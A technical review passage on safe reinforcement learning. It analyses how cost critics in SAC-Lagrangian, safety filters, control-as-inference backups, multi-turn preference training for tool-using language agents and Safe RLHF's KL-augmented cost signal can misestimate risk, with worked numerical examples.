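2. A cost critic learns towards $c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$, where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $a'$ is a fresh action from the current policy.
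3. The actor minimizes $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min_i Q_{r,i}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost.
4. The multiplier rises when the predicted cost is above the limit $d$ and falls when it is below.

Designers usually set a limit on the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, so they have to convert it before comparing it with a discounted critic's estimate. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) multiplies the episode limit by $(1-\gamma^T)/(T(1-\gamma))$ for an episode of $T$ steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5.

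The open-source library OmniSafe (2023) implements the actor's loss as written above, except that it divides the whole loss by $1+\lambda$. After a warm-up period, it updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the measured cost of training episodes instead of the critic's prediction, so a critic that underestimates cost can't directly switch off the penalty.

### Whether entropy enters the cost estimate

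Most published equations leave entropy out of the cost critic's target. Yang and colleagues define the cost critic by an ordinary Bellman equation. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) includes entropy in the reward critics' target but not in the cost critic's. The algorithm printed in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has no entropy in either target, which makes it resemble SACLite.

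To check whether OmniSafe's SAC-Lag includes entropy in its cost target, an auditor would have to read the library's ordinary SAC class as well as the SAC-Lag file. The SAC-Lag file defines the actor's loss and the multiplier's update, but the algorithm inherits its cost-critic update from the SAC class. Li and colleagues describe their critic updates as the same as those of truncated quantile critics, a SAC variant whose reward target includes entropy. Taken literally, this description would mean that their cost target includes entropy too.

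Leaving the entropy term in the cost critics' target would cause a large error here. Suppose a programmer copies the reward critics' target and replaces only the reward with the cost. If the robot has two action dimensions, its policy has reached the usual target entropy of −2, and $\alpha=0.1$, the entropy term subtracts 0.2 for every later step. At $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers the cost estimate by about 20, while the limit is only 2.5. Costs are never negative, so estimates far below zero would make the mistake easy to spot. With positive entropy, the same mistake would make the estimates too high, which is harder to notice.

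### What entropy still changes

If the cost critic's target contains no entropy term and the critic learns it exactly, it predicts the plain discounted cost of the policy used in training. But that policy is still trained with reward critics that include entropy.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between a narrow aisle, which has no cost, and an open hall with an expected discounted cost of 2. Both routes earn the same reward, but the hall leaves more room for random steering, which adds 4 to its soft value. At $\alpha=0.1$, the robot chooses the hall with probability

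$$P(\text{hall})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(2\lambda-4)/0.1}}$$

If the cost limit is 0.5, the robot may enter the hall at most a quarter of the time, and $\lambda$ has to reach about 2.05. With plain reward critics, 0.055 would be enough. If $\lambda$ starts near zero and training uses simple gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.0003, $\lambda$ takes roughly 4,500 updates to reach 2. For most of those updates, the robot almost always chooses the hall, even though the cost critic may be exactly right.

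Once $\lambda$ is high enough, the sampled policy meets the limit with either kind of reward critic, but the mode policy may not. If the limit were 1.5, the sampled policy could enter the hall 75% of the time, but the mode policy would enter it every time, at a cost of 2. With a limit of 0.5, the mode policy would always take the aisle and incur no cost. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, update the multiplier using sampled actions during training but report results from deterministic test runs.

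Yang and colleagues recommend a low minimum entropy, or none, for safety-critical tasks because a more deterministic policy carries less risk. This would reduce both problems, but the robot still needs some randomness early in training to explore.

### Low estimates from selection

Wu and colleagues compared SAC-Lag's cost critic with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes under the current policy. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit. They attribute the underestimation to the actor favoring actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, which is the maximization bias of Q-learning with the sign reversed.

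Small errors are enough to make the critic underestimate cost substantially. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 0.03 too low on average. If new errors of this size enter at every backup and the policy always takes the action with the lowest estimate, the underestimate grows to about 3 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is more than the cost limit of 2.5.

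Wu and colleagues point out that errors matter less in a reward critic than in a cost critic. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 3, the estimate is 2 and the limit is 2.5, the multiplier falls when it should rise. OmniSafe avoids this by updating the multiplier with measured costs, but its actor still relies on the critic to choose between actions.

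Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in constrained policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and in a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller. Neither method has a soft critic. They estimated the true costs by averaging 1,000 episodes, and the critics' predictions were consistently too low across several environments. This is the best evidence that cost critics can be too optimistic even without entropy regularization.

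Wu and colleagues correct the bias by training four to six cost critics from different starting weights. They replace the single estimate with the critics' mean plus $k$ standard deviations, usually with $k=0.5$, and add a quadratic penalty to stabilize training near the cost limit. With $k=0$, violations increased significantly, and on two navigation tasks even the final policy exceeded the limit. The correction works only if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. On a task with sparse costs, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. The correction would also miss the error from a mistaken entropy term, because the term would shift every critic's estimate by about the same amount.

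Gao and colleagues instead keep a memory of unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates measured costs and falls when it overestimates them. The weight also fades over training so that the critic can converge. The method significantly reduced violations, with rewards comparable to those of other methods. But while the extra cost is active, the critic's prediction includes a cost that the robot will not incur, much as a soft value includes an entropy term.

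Li and colleagues train five cost critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs. They pool all the predictions and can discard the lowest few. On navigation tasks, where they discarded none, the estimation error converged to zero, while competing methods were too conservative or unstable. Early in training, however, their critics also underestimated the cost, and the policies violated the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, this underestimation is the main bottleneck, rather than how the agent explores.

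They also tested the methods in simulated driving, with 2,000 test runs per scenario. At an intersection, SAC-Lag had 33 collisions, Wu and colleagues' method had 23, and the new method had 12. When overtaking on a highway, the counts were 194, 186 and 99. The new method also explores differently, but a version with the same critics and an older exploration rule had 18 collisions at the intersection and 97 when overtaking. This suggests the critics account for much of the improvement, although the older rule made the car run out of time in 887 of the overtaking runs. Each driving policy came from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

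### An experiment that would separate the causes

These comparisons don't show how much entropy adds to the problem in SAC. Wu and colleagues varied $k$, the quadratic penalty, the number of critics and the number of updates per step, but not the temperature $\alpha$. Li and colleagues tuned the temperature automatically for speed limits and driving but switched tuning off for navigation. Those tasks also differ in their discount factors, network sizes and cost limits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the temperature's effect. Keswani and colleagues' main ablations change the reward critics' optimizer and how much of the cost distribution's tail the method limits.

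Temperature could affect the cost critic's error even if the cost target contains no entropy. A colder policy exploits the critic's mistakes more strongly. Suppose many actions are otherwise equal and the critic's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The softmax weights each action by $e^{-\lambda\epsilon/\alpha}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in its cost estimate, so the average error under the policy is

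$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon]=-\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma=0.02$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.2 reduces the shortfall per backup from 0.02 to 0.002. A higher temperature could therefore make the cost critic more accurate while making the policy more dangerous.

In a useful ablation, researchers would train SAC-Lag at several fixed temperatures, with and without entropy in the reward critics' target. They would update the multiplier from measured costs so that critic errors couldn't change the penalty. They would also train a second cost critic on the same data without letting it influence the actor, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their plain reward critic. At regular intervals, they would compare both cost critics' estimates with the discounted cost of many test episodes, some with sampled actions and some with the mode policy.

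| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The actor's cost critic is too low, but the passive one is accurate | Selection |
| Both cost critics are too low by a similar amount | Sparse data or too little training |
| Both are accurate, but the true cost rises when the reward critics include entropy | Entropy attracts the policy to costly states |
| Both are accurate for sampled actions but wrong for the mode policy | The critics describe a different policy from the one being tested |

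The causes could also occur together, so the experiment needs every combination of settings. It also needs enough test episodes to capture rare accidents. If 1% of episodes end in an accident, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and even an accurate critic would then appear too pessimistic.

### Critics for the worst episodes

Even an accurate estimate of expected cost can obscure rare episodes with very high costs. Yang and colleagues tested a navigation task in which each step in a hazardous area costs 1 and the average episode may cost at most 15. Over 300 test runs, SAC-Lag's average cost was 14.3, within the limit, but the worst 10% of runs averaged 141.8 and the rest averaged about 0.1.

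Their method, WCSAC, limits the CVaR of cost instead of its mean. One network predicts the mean future cost $Q_c$ and another predicts its variance $V_c$. The method treats the cost as normally distributed, so the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is

$$\text{CVaR}_{10\%}=Q_c+1.755\sqrt{V_c}$$

This estimate replaces $Q_c$ in both the actor's loss and the multiplier's update. With the limit applied to the worst 10%, the average cost fell to 1.4 and the worst 10% of runs averaged 14.3. The robot also did less of its task, with an average return of −0.43 compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lag.

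A normal distribution fits rare accidents badly. If SAC-Lag's 30 bad runs each had a cost of 142 and the other runs had zero cost, the formula would put the average of the worst 10% at 89 instead of 142, even with the exact mean and variance. Keswani and colleagues avoid assuming a normal distribution by learning the quantiles of the cost distribution directly. They also criticize WCSAC for updating the multiplier from the critic, because the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. They instead update the multiplier from the worst of the recent episodes.

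The quantile critic still has to be accurate. Keswani and colleagues prove that if its root-mean-square quantile error is $\delta$, the error in the CVaR of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about $3.2\delta$ for the worst 10% and $10\delta$ for the worst 1%.

On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, their method had the lowest average cost on seven, including one tie, and stayed within the limit on all ten. SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four. These results are averages over five training runs and don't show the tail of the cost distribution, which the method is designed to control. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit.

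WCSAC's standard deviation measures how much the cost varies between episodes, while the one used by Wu and colleagues measures how much their critics disagree about the average cost. A tail critic can offset some of the actor's incentive to act randomly, because it assigns a high cost to random actions where they occasionally cause accidents. But both tail-cost methods still include entropy in their reward critics, and the actor can still favor actions whose tail cost the critic underestimates.

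### Safety filters that learn the worst future margin

A safety filter lets an ordinary controller do the task and intervenes only when the controller's next action looks dangerous. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide such a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks proposed actions and a rule for overriding them. One common monitor comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Its value is the worst safety margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible:

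$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}h(s_t)$$

Here $h(s)$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers for overlap. States with $V(s)\ge0$ form the viability kernel.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, use SAC to learn this value for robots with two arms. Their critic learns towards

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\big\{h(s),\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big\}$$

The robot carries out the controller's proposed action if the critic's value for that action is at least zero. Otherwise, the learned safe policy takes over, using its mean action in tests. Entropy appears in the actor's loss but not in the critic's target, and $\alpha$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 gradient steps. If $h$ is in meters, one unit of entropy in the actor's loss initially offsets 20 cm of clearance, and later 2 cm. *MAGICS*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), which trains a robot's controller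 against an adversary, likewise includes entropy in the actors' objective but not in the critic's loss.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on five robots and five tasks, using a controller that did not account for a box in the robot's path. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots used in its training and to 49.8% on the other robots. On one of the robots left out of training, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The filter reduced task success from 32.2% to 23.7% on robots used in training and to 29.4% on the others. These results are for the whole filter, so they can't show how much its treatment of entropy helped.

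An entropy term in the critic's target could make the filter miss a collision. Suppose an arm is 2 cm from the box, and the controller's next action would push it 2 cm into the box, where it would stay. With CrossSafe's discount factor of 0.9, the target is $0.1\times0.02+0.9\times(-0.02)=-0.016$, so the filter intervenes. SAC's reward critics add $-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')$ to the next state's value. If the safety critic did the same for a robot with 12 joints and a policy uniform from −1 to 1 in each, the entropy would be 8.3, which adds 0.17 at $\alpha=0.02$. The next state's value would then exceed the current margin of 0.02. Because the target uses the smaller of the two, it would become +0.02, and the filter would let the arm hit the box.

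Positive entropy can't raise the target above the current margin, so it does no harm in a state where the margin will never shrink. It hides only future danger, which the filter is supposed to detect. The apparent safe set expands to include states from which the robot can't avoid a collision.

Negative entropy moves the boundary the other way. At an entropy of −12, the usual target for 12 joints, the entropy term subtracts 0.24 from the next state's value. A robot that stays parked half a meter from the box has a value of $0.5-0.9\times0.24/0.1=-1.66$ instead of 0.5, and the filter intervenes unnecessarily. Which error occurs could depend on the units of the action. If each joint can move by up to 0.12 radians per step in either direction, the uniform policy from the previous example has an entropy of about −17 when actions are measured in radians.

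Even without entropy in the target, the learned boundary isn't exact. If an arm stays 2 cm from the box until an unavoidable 2 cm overlap, discounting makes its value positive seven steps before contact. At CrossSafe's 25 steps per second, the filter could let the controller enter a state from which a collision 0.28 seconds later is unavoidable. The training policy's randomness can instead make the value too low. The critic can't search a continuous range for the best next action, so it relies on one sampled from the actor, which will often be less safe than the best one. Lowering $\alpha$ during training reduces this underestimation and brings the training policy closer to the mean action that the robot uses in tests.

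## Backups that overweight lucky outcomes in random environments

Every soft critic described so far weights each possible next state by its probability, so if an action leads to a fall half the time, the fall gets half the weight. The theory behind maximum-entropy methods also yields another backup, which gives lucky outcomes more weight than their probability and may give a severe accident almost no weight.

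### Inferring actions from assumed success

Control as inference treats planning as a statistical question: if everything went well, what did the agent probably do? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches a yes-or-no event to every step, with probability

$$P(\text{success at step }t\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\!\big(r(s_t,a_t)/\alpha\big)$$

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. At $\alpha=1$, the probability of success is 1 for a reward of 0 and 0.000045 for a reward of −10. The method assumes success at every step and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took.

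The probability of success from now on is the probability at this step times the average probability from the next state. Define $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ as $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the success probability from that point. Then

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\big]$$

Bayes' rule gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, which is the familiar softmax. But the backup takes a log-mean-exp over next states, where the ordinary soft backup takes $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. The exponential function curves upward, so by Jensen's inequality

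$$\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The two sides are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. Otherwise the backup is optimistic, and it passes the error on to earlier states.

Suppose a robot can take either a shortcut across a wet floor or a detour with a certain reward of −1. The shortcut is equally likely to give a reward of 0 or end in a fall worth −10. At $\alpha=1$, the shortcut's value is $\log(0.5+0.5e^{-10})$, or −0.69, which is higher than the detour's even though the shortcut's mean reward is −5. The softmax policy takes the shortcut 58% of the time, compared with 2% under the ordinary backup, and the mode policy always takes it.

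A larger penalty doesn't help. If the fall were worth −1,000, the shortcut would still score −0.69, because the exponentials of −10 and −1,000 are both practically zero. The shortcut scores higher than the detour until the chance of a fall reaches about 63%, however bad the fall is. Raising the penalty did make the policy safer in the cliff tasks of Massiani and colleagues, where each action had only one possible outcome.

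Lowering the temperature increases this error, although it reduces most of the errors in earlier sections. The shortcut scores −3.80 at $\alpha=10$ and −0.07 at $\alpha=0.1$, and its score approaches that of the best possible outcome as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The identity that Schulman and colleagues derived for actions explains the score if outcomes take the place of actions:

$$\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[V(s')]-\alpha\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

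The backup values an action as if the agent could replace the true odds $p$ with better odds $q$ and be penalized only for the change. On the wet floor, the best $q$ reduces the chance of a fall from one in two to about one in 22,000. The penalty is $\log 2$, or 0.69, which accounts for almost the whole score. Levine points out that an agent with even a little influence over the dynamics would "remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions", but a real robot has no such influence.

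### Fixing the dynamics

Levine fixes this by approximating the inferred distribution over episodes with one that keeps the true starting states and transition probabilities and lets only the policy change. The transition probabilities then cancel in the KL divergence between the two distributions, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing expected reward plus entropy. Solving this backwards from the last step gives the usual soft Bellman backup. It still uses a log-sum-exp over actions, because the agent chooses them, but it takes an ordinary average over next states, so the shortcut scores −5.

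Soft Q-learning, standard SAC and maximum-entropy policy gradients all optimize this repaired objective and don't have the bias. SAC's critic learns from one sampled next state at a time, but it minimizes squared error, which pulls its prediction towards the mean of the targets. Fitting exponentiated values with the same loss would bring the bias back, because the network would then learn the mean of the exponentials.

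### From risk-seeking to worst-case values

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give the agent and the environment separate temperatures. Let $\mu$ be one divided by the environment's temperature. An uncertain outcome then has the value

$$\frac1\mu\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(\mu V(s'))\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[V]+\frac{\mu}{2}\text{Var}[V]$$

where the approximation holds for small $\mu$. (Ortega and Braun print a minus sign before the variance, which contradicts their own account of risk aversion.) A positive $\mu$ rewards variability, and a negative one penalizes it. When $\mu$ equals $1/\alpha$, the result is the backup from exact inference, in which the agent treats the environment's move "as if it was his own move". SAC combines a positive temperature for the agent with $\mu=0$ for the environment.

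| μ | Equal chances of 0 and −10 | 1% chance of −10, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | −3.80 | −0.06 |
| 0 (ordinary mean) | −5.00 | −0.10 |
| −0.1 | −6.20 | −0.17 |
| −1 | −9.31 | −5.40 |
| −∞ (worst case) | −10.00 | −10.00 |

A negative $\mu$ may be a sensible choice for a cautious robot, but it makes the value a poor forecast of reward. Someone who read −5.40 as the expected reward would infer a 54% chance of a fall when the true chance is 1%.

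Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, obtain the same range of risk attitudes by changing the measure of distance between the approximation and the inferred distribution. They use the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that includes the KL divergence. Its parameter, here called $\eta$, sets the attitude to risk, and at a temperature of 1 it corresponds to $-\mu$. Policies are risk-averse when $\eta$ is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative. The method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy control as $\eta$ approaches 0, and the policy becomes the one from exact inference as $\eta$ approaches −1. They also derive a risk-sensitive version of SAC that needs only small changes to the standard algorithm.

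They prove that if the dynamics are deterministic, the same policy is optimal for every $\eta$, which matters for language models. Under the softmax policy, $Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $V(s)$ for every action, so the policy's randomness creates no spread in the regularized return. The attitude to risk can therefore change the optimal policy only when the environment is random.

### Learning from episodes that went well

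Some methods skip the backup and imitate episodes with good outcomes, which can reward luck in much the same way. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines Decision Transformer, which predicts the action that would lead to a requested return. In the paper's example, one action returns +10 or −10 with equal probability, for a mean of 0, and the other returns 6 or 4, for a mean of 5. Requesting a return of 10, the highest in the data, makes the model choose the first action. Trajectory Transformer makes the same choice because it searches over actions and outcomes together and keeps the best predicted sequence.

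Villaflor and colleagues consider this dangerous for self-driving cars, where the same turn can end safely or in a crash, depending on what other drivers do. To avoid this, they train separate models for the car's behavior and the world's response, then choose behavior that does well under the worst predicted response. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove that a related method fails to converge to the optimal policy in a wide class of random environments.

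However, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if success is a true yes-or-no goal, exactly imitating the actions in successful episodes never lowers the success rate. This result covers rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a language model on its own best answers. Each action gains probability in proportion to how often it led to success, so a reliable action gains more than a lucky one.

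The wet-floor result is consistent with this theorem. Under the definition used in control as inference, the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.50 and the detour with probability 0.37, so preferring the shortcut raises the "success" rate. The problem is that this definition barely distinguishes a bad fall from a catastrophic one. Russo finds a similar problem when developers count an episode as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. In an example with 100 options, one reliably pays about 0.9, while the others vary between high and low payoffs and average 0.5. Moderately high thresholds favor the reliable option, but very high ones favor the volatile options.

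In random environments, risk estimates need more care than policies because successful episodes include lucky outcomes that the new policy can't reproduce. If the robot kept data only from its successful crossings of the wet floor, that data would contain no falls.

### Random tool results in language model training

A language model that writes a single response works in a deterministic environment. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so a log-mean-exp over next states has only one term and equals the ordinary mean. Backups in single-turn training therefore don't overweight lucky outcomes. A log-mean-exp over the model's own continuations averages over the model's choices rather than over random outcomes in the environment.

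An agent that uses tools or talks to a user receives text that it didn't write. A search engine may return different pages, a server may time out, and a user may reply in many ways. If training scores this text as if the agent had chosen it, the agent gets credit for lucky outcomes.

Preference training is the clearest case. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate critic. It uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward and raises it for the preferred response. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, note that earlier attempts at multi-turn DPO treated tool messages as regular text from the model. They derive the correct values, which average over tool results and use a log-mean-exp only over the model's actions. For an episode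 with $H$ turns and total reward $u$, these values give

$$u=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{h+1})]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the tool results were than expected. $V(s_1)$ cancels when both episodes start from the same prompt, but the sum doesn't. Xiong and colleagues drop the sum because their tool runs code, whose output depends only on what the model wrote. They state that the resulting loss is biased when the replies are random, as with a human user.

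Masking leaves the tool's tokens out of the loss, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck. Xiong and colleagues' loss already contains only the model's own tokens, yet the preference label still depends on what the tool returned. For example, suppose an agent can either run an untested script or follow a slower procedure that always scores −1. The script wipes a database in 10% of runs, which scores −100, and otherwise works, which scores 0. Assume that $\beta=1$, that the reference model chooses each option half the time and predicts the script's results accurately, and that preferences follow the usual logistic model. With unlimited data, the trained policies would be as follows.

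| Treatment of the tool result | Runs the script | Loses the database |
|---|---|---|
| Average over results | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Score the result as the model's own text | 71% | 7.1% |
| Mask the result in DPO | 66% | 6.6% |

The second row is the log-mean-exp backup in another form. In the third row, the script wins 73% of comparisons when it works and practically none when it fails, so it wins 66% overall. A wiped database counts as one lost comparison, no matter how much harm it does. Masked DPO also undervalues actions with a small chance of a very large gain, so it isn't always optimistic.

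Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck and correcting each comparison for it, but leave this to future work. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses a Q-function for preferences between whole conversations. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) puts the environment's feedback in the state, not the action, but its formal model allows only one next state for each action, which excludes the randomness that causes the problem.

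Masking works better in online reinforcement learning. PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learn from the rewards of fresh episodes. GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of sampled answers. A run that wipes the database counts toward the average with its full reward of −100. With the tool's tokens masked, the model gets credit only for its own tokens, and the effects of random outcomes in the environment average out over many runs.

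Training usually masks text that the model did not generate. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, masks retrieved text in both the policy loss and the KL penalty. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a simulated user, excludes user messages and tool outputs from the policy loss. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks them too, although it assumes deterministic transitions. *Turn-PPO* (2025) warns that the critic is still noisy with masking, because the state grows by one token within a response but by a whole block of text between responses.

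Two experiments compared training with and without the mask. In *Search-R1*, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 43.1% of questions correctly with masking and 34.3% without, averaged over seven datasets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a simulated one, found a smaller gap with a 3-billion-parameter model, 36.1% with masking and 34.5% without. Both report that masking made training more stable. But accuracy can fall for many reasons when a model trains on text it didn't write, so these results don't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from optimism about luck.

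Training a model to predict tool results differs from giving it credit for them. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate recorded episodes and predict terminal output at the same time, then applied ordinary GRPO. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model's single-attempt success rate was 7.2% with prediction training and 5.6% without it. The larger model did slightly worse on a single attempt with prediction training (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks within 16 attempts. Such predictions could still be too optimistic if developers kept only successful episodes from a random environment.

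None of these studies compares an agent's expected failure rate with its actual one, so the size of the bias in trained language models is unknown. A direct test would be to give agents a tool that fails at a known random rate, train them with masked DPO, unmasked DPO and a value-based method, and count how often each agent uses the tool as failures become more severe. An agent whose training averages correctly over the tool's outcomes should keep reducing its use as severity rises, while the DPO agents' use should soon stop changing.

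## The KL penalty inside Safe RLHF's cost signal

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fine-tune language models to give answers that are helpful but not harmful. It treats harm as a separate cost with a limit, much as SAC-Lagrangian does for robots. The cost signal also contains half of the KL penalty, so the cost critic predicts a mixture of harm and distance from the reference policy.

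In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers label each answer in a pair safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which train it to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

PPO then trains the language model to raise the average reward score, while a multiplier $\lambda$ pushes the average cost score below a limit. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

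### Half the penalty in each signal

The main statement of the problem contains no KL penalty, which appears only in an appendix on training. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ its number of tokens, and $s_t$ the prompt plus the tokens before token $a_t$. The reward model's score $R$ and the cost model's score $C$ arrive only at the last token:

$$r_t^{\text{RM}}=\begin{cases}0, & t<T\\ R(x,y), & t=T\end{cases}\qquad c_t^{\text{CM}}=\begin{cases}0, & t<T\\ C(x,y), & t=T\end{cases}$$

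The KL term arrives at every token, and Dai and colleagues split it evenly between the two signals:

$$r_t^{\text{KL}}=-\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat r_t=r_t^{\text{RM}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,r_t^{\text{KL}},\qquad \hat c_t=c_t^{\text{CM}}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,r_t^{\text{KL}}$$

Since $r_t^{\text{KL}}$ is negative on average, the split lowers the reward and raises the cost. The reason for it lies in the next step, where the method subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and divides by $1+\lambda$, which stops the updates from growing with the multiplier:

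$$\frac{\hat r_t-\lambda\hat c_t}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r_t^{\text{RM}}-\lambda c_t^{\text{CM}}}{1+\lambda}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,r_t^{\text{KL}}$$

The reward contributes $\beta/2$ of KL and the cost contributes $\lambda\beta/2$. Together they make $(1+\lambda)\beta/2$, and the division leaves $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier is. If the whole penalty sat in the reward, its weight after division would be $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, which fades as $\lambda$ rises. (PPO clips the reward and cost terms separately, so the sum is exact only until clipping takes effect.)

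The KL weight is constant after the division, but the amount of regularization isn't, because the division also shrinks the scores. The best policy depends on the KL weight relative to $R-\lambda C$. The table uses $\beta=0.1$, as Safe RLHF does in all three rounds.

| λ | After division, all KL in reward | After division, split | Relative to R − λC, all KL in reward | Relative to R − λC, split |
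|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the Safe RLHF problem with KL in the objective only. For a fixed multiplier, their best policy has the usual form for a KL penalty, with weights $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$ on the reference. Under the split, the exponent becomes

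$$\frac{2\,(R-\lambda C)}{\beta\,(1+\lambda)}$$

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, this approaches $-2C/\beta$, or $-20C$ at $\beta=0.1$. Even with a very large $\lambda$, a cost score 0.1 higher makes an answer only about seven times less likely relative to the reference. If the KL penalty were only in the objective, the same $\lambda$ would give the higher-cost answer a probability near zero. Under the split, a cost difference of 1 gives a factor of about 500 million, so at this $\beta$ the cap matters only for small differences.

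### What the cost critic learns

The cost critic learns from $\hat c_t$, so its value for an unfinished answer is, ignoring discounting,

$$V_{\hat c}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(x,y)\mid s_t\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\;\Big|\;s_t\Big]$$

The first term is the expected harm score under the current policy. The second is $\beta/2$ times the remaining KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative. The critic therefore overestimates the cost model's expected score, unless the current policy still matches the reference, in which case the estimate is exact.

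Suppose the policy accumulates 20 nats of KL over a whole answer (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At $\beta=0.1$, this adds 1.0 to the predicted cost at the start. If the answer's expected cost score is −0.5, which counts as safe, the critic predicts +0.5, which counts as harmful. The error shrinks as the model writes, because only future KL counts. It is 0.5 with 10 nats left and close to zero near the last token. The predicted cost may therefore fall partway through an answer only because less text remains.

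The KL term raises the predicted cost when a model drifts from the reference, even if the drift makes the model safer. Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, and training produces a model that always refuses, in the same words. Its KL divergence on that request is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which adds 0.35 to the predicted cost. A model that still behaved like the reference and almost always complied would get no such addition. The cost model's scores will usually differ enough that the safer model still has the lower predicted cost, but the KL term narrows the gap.

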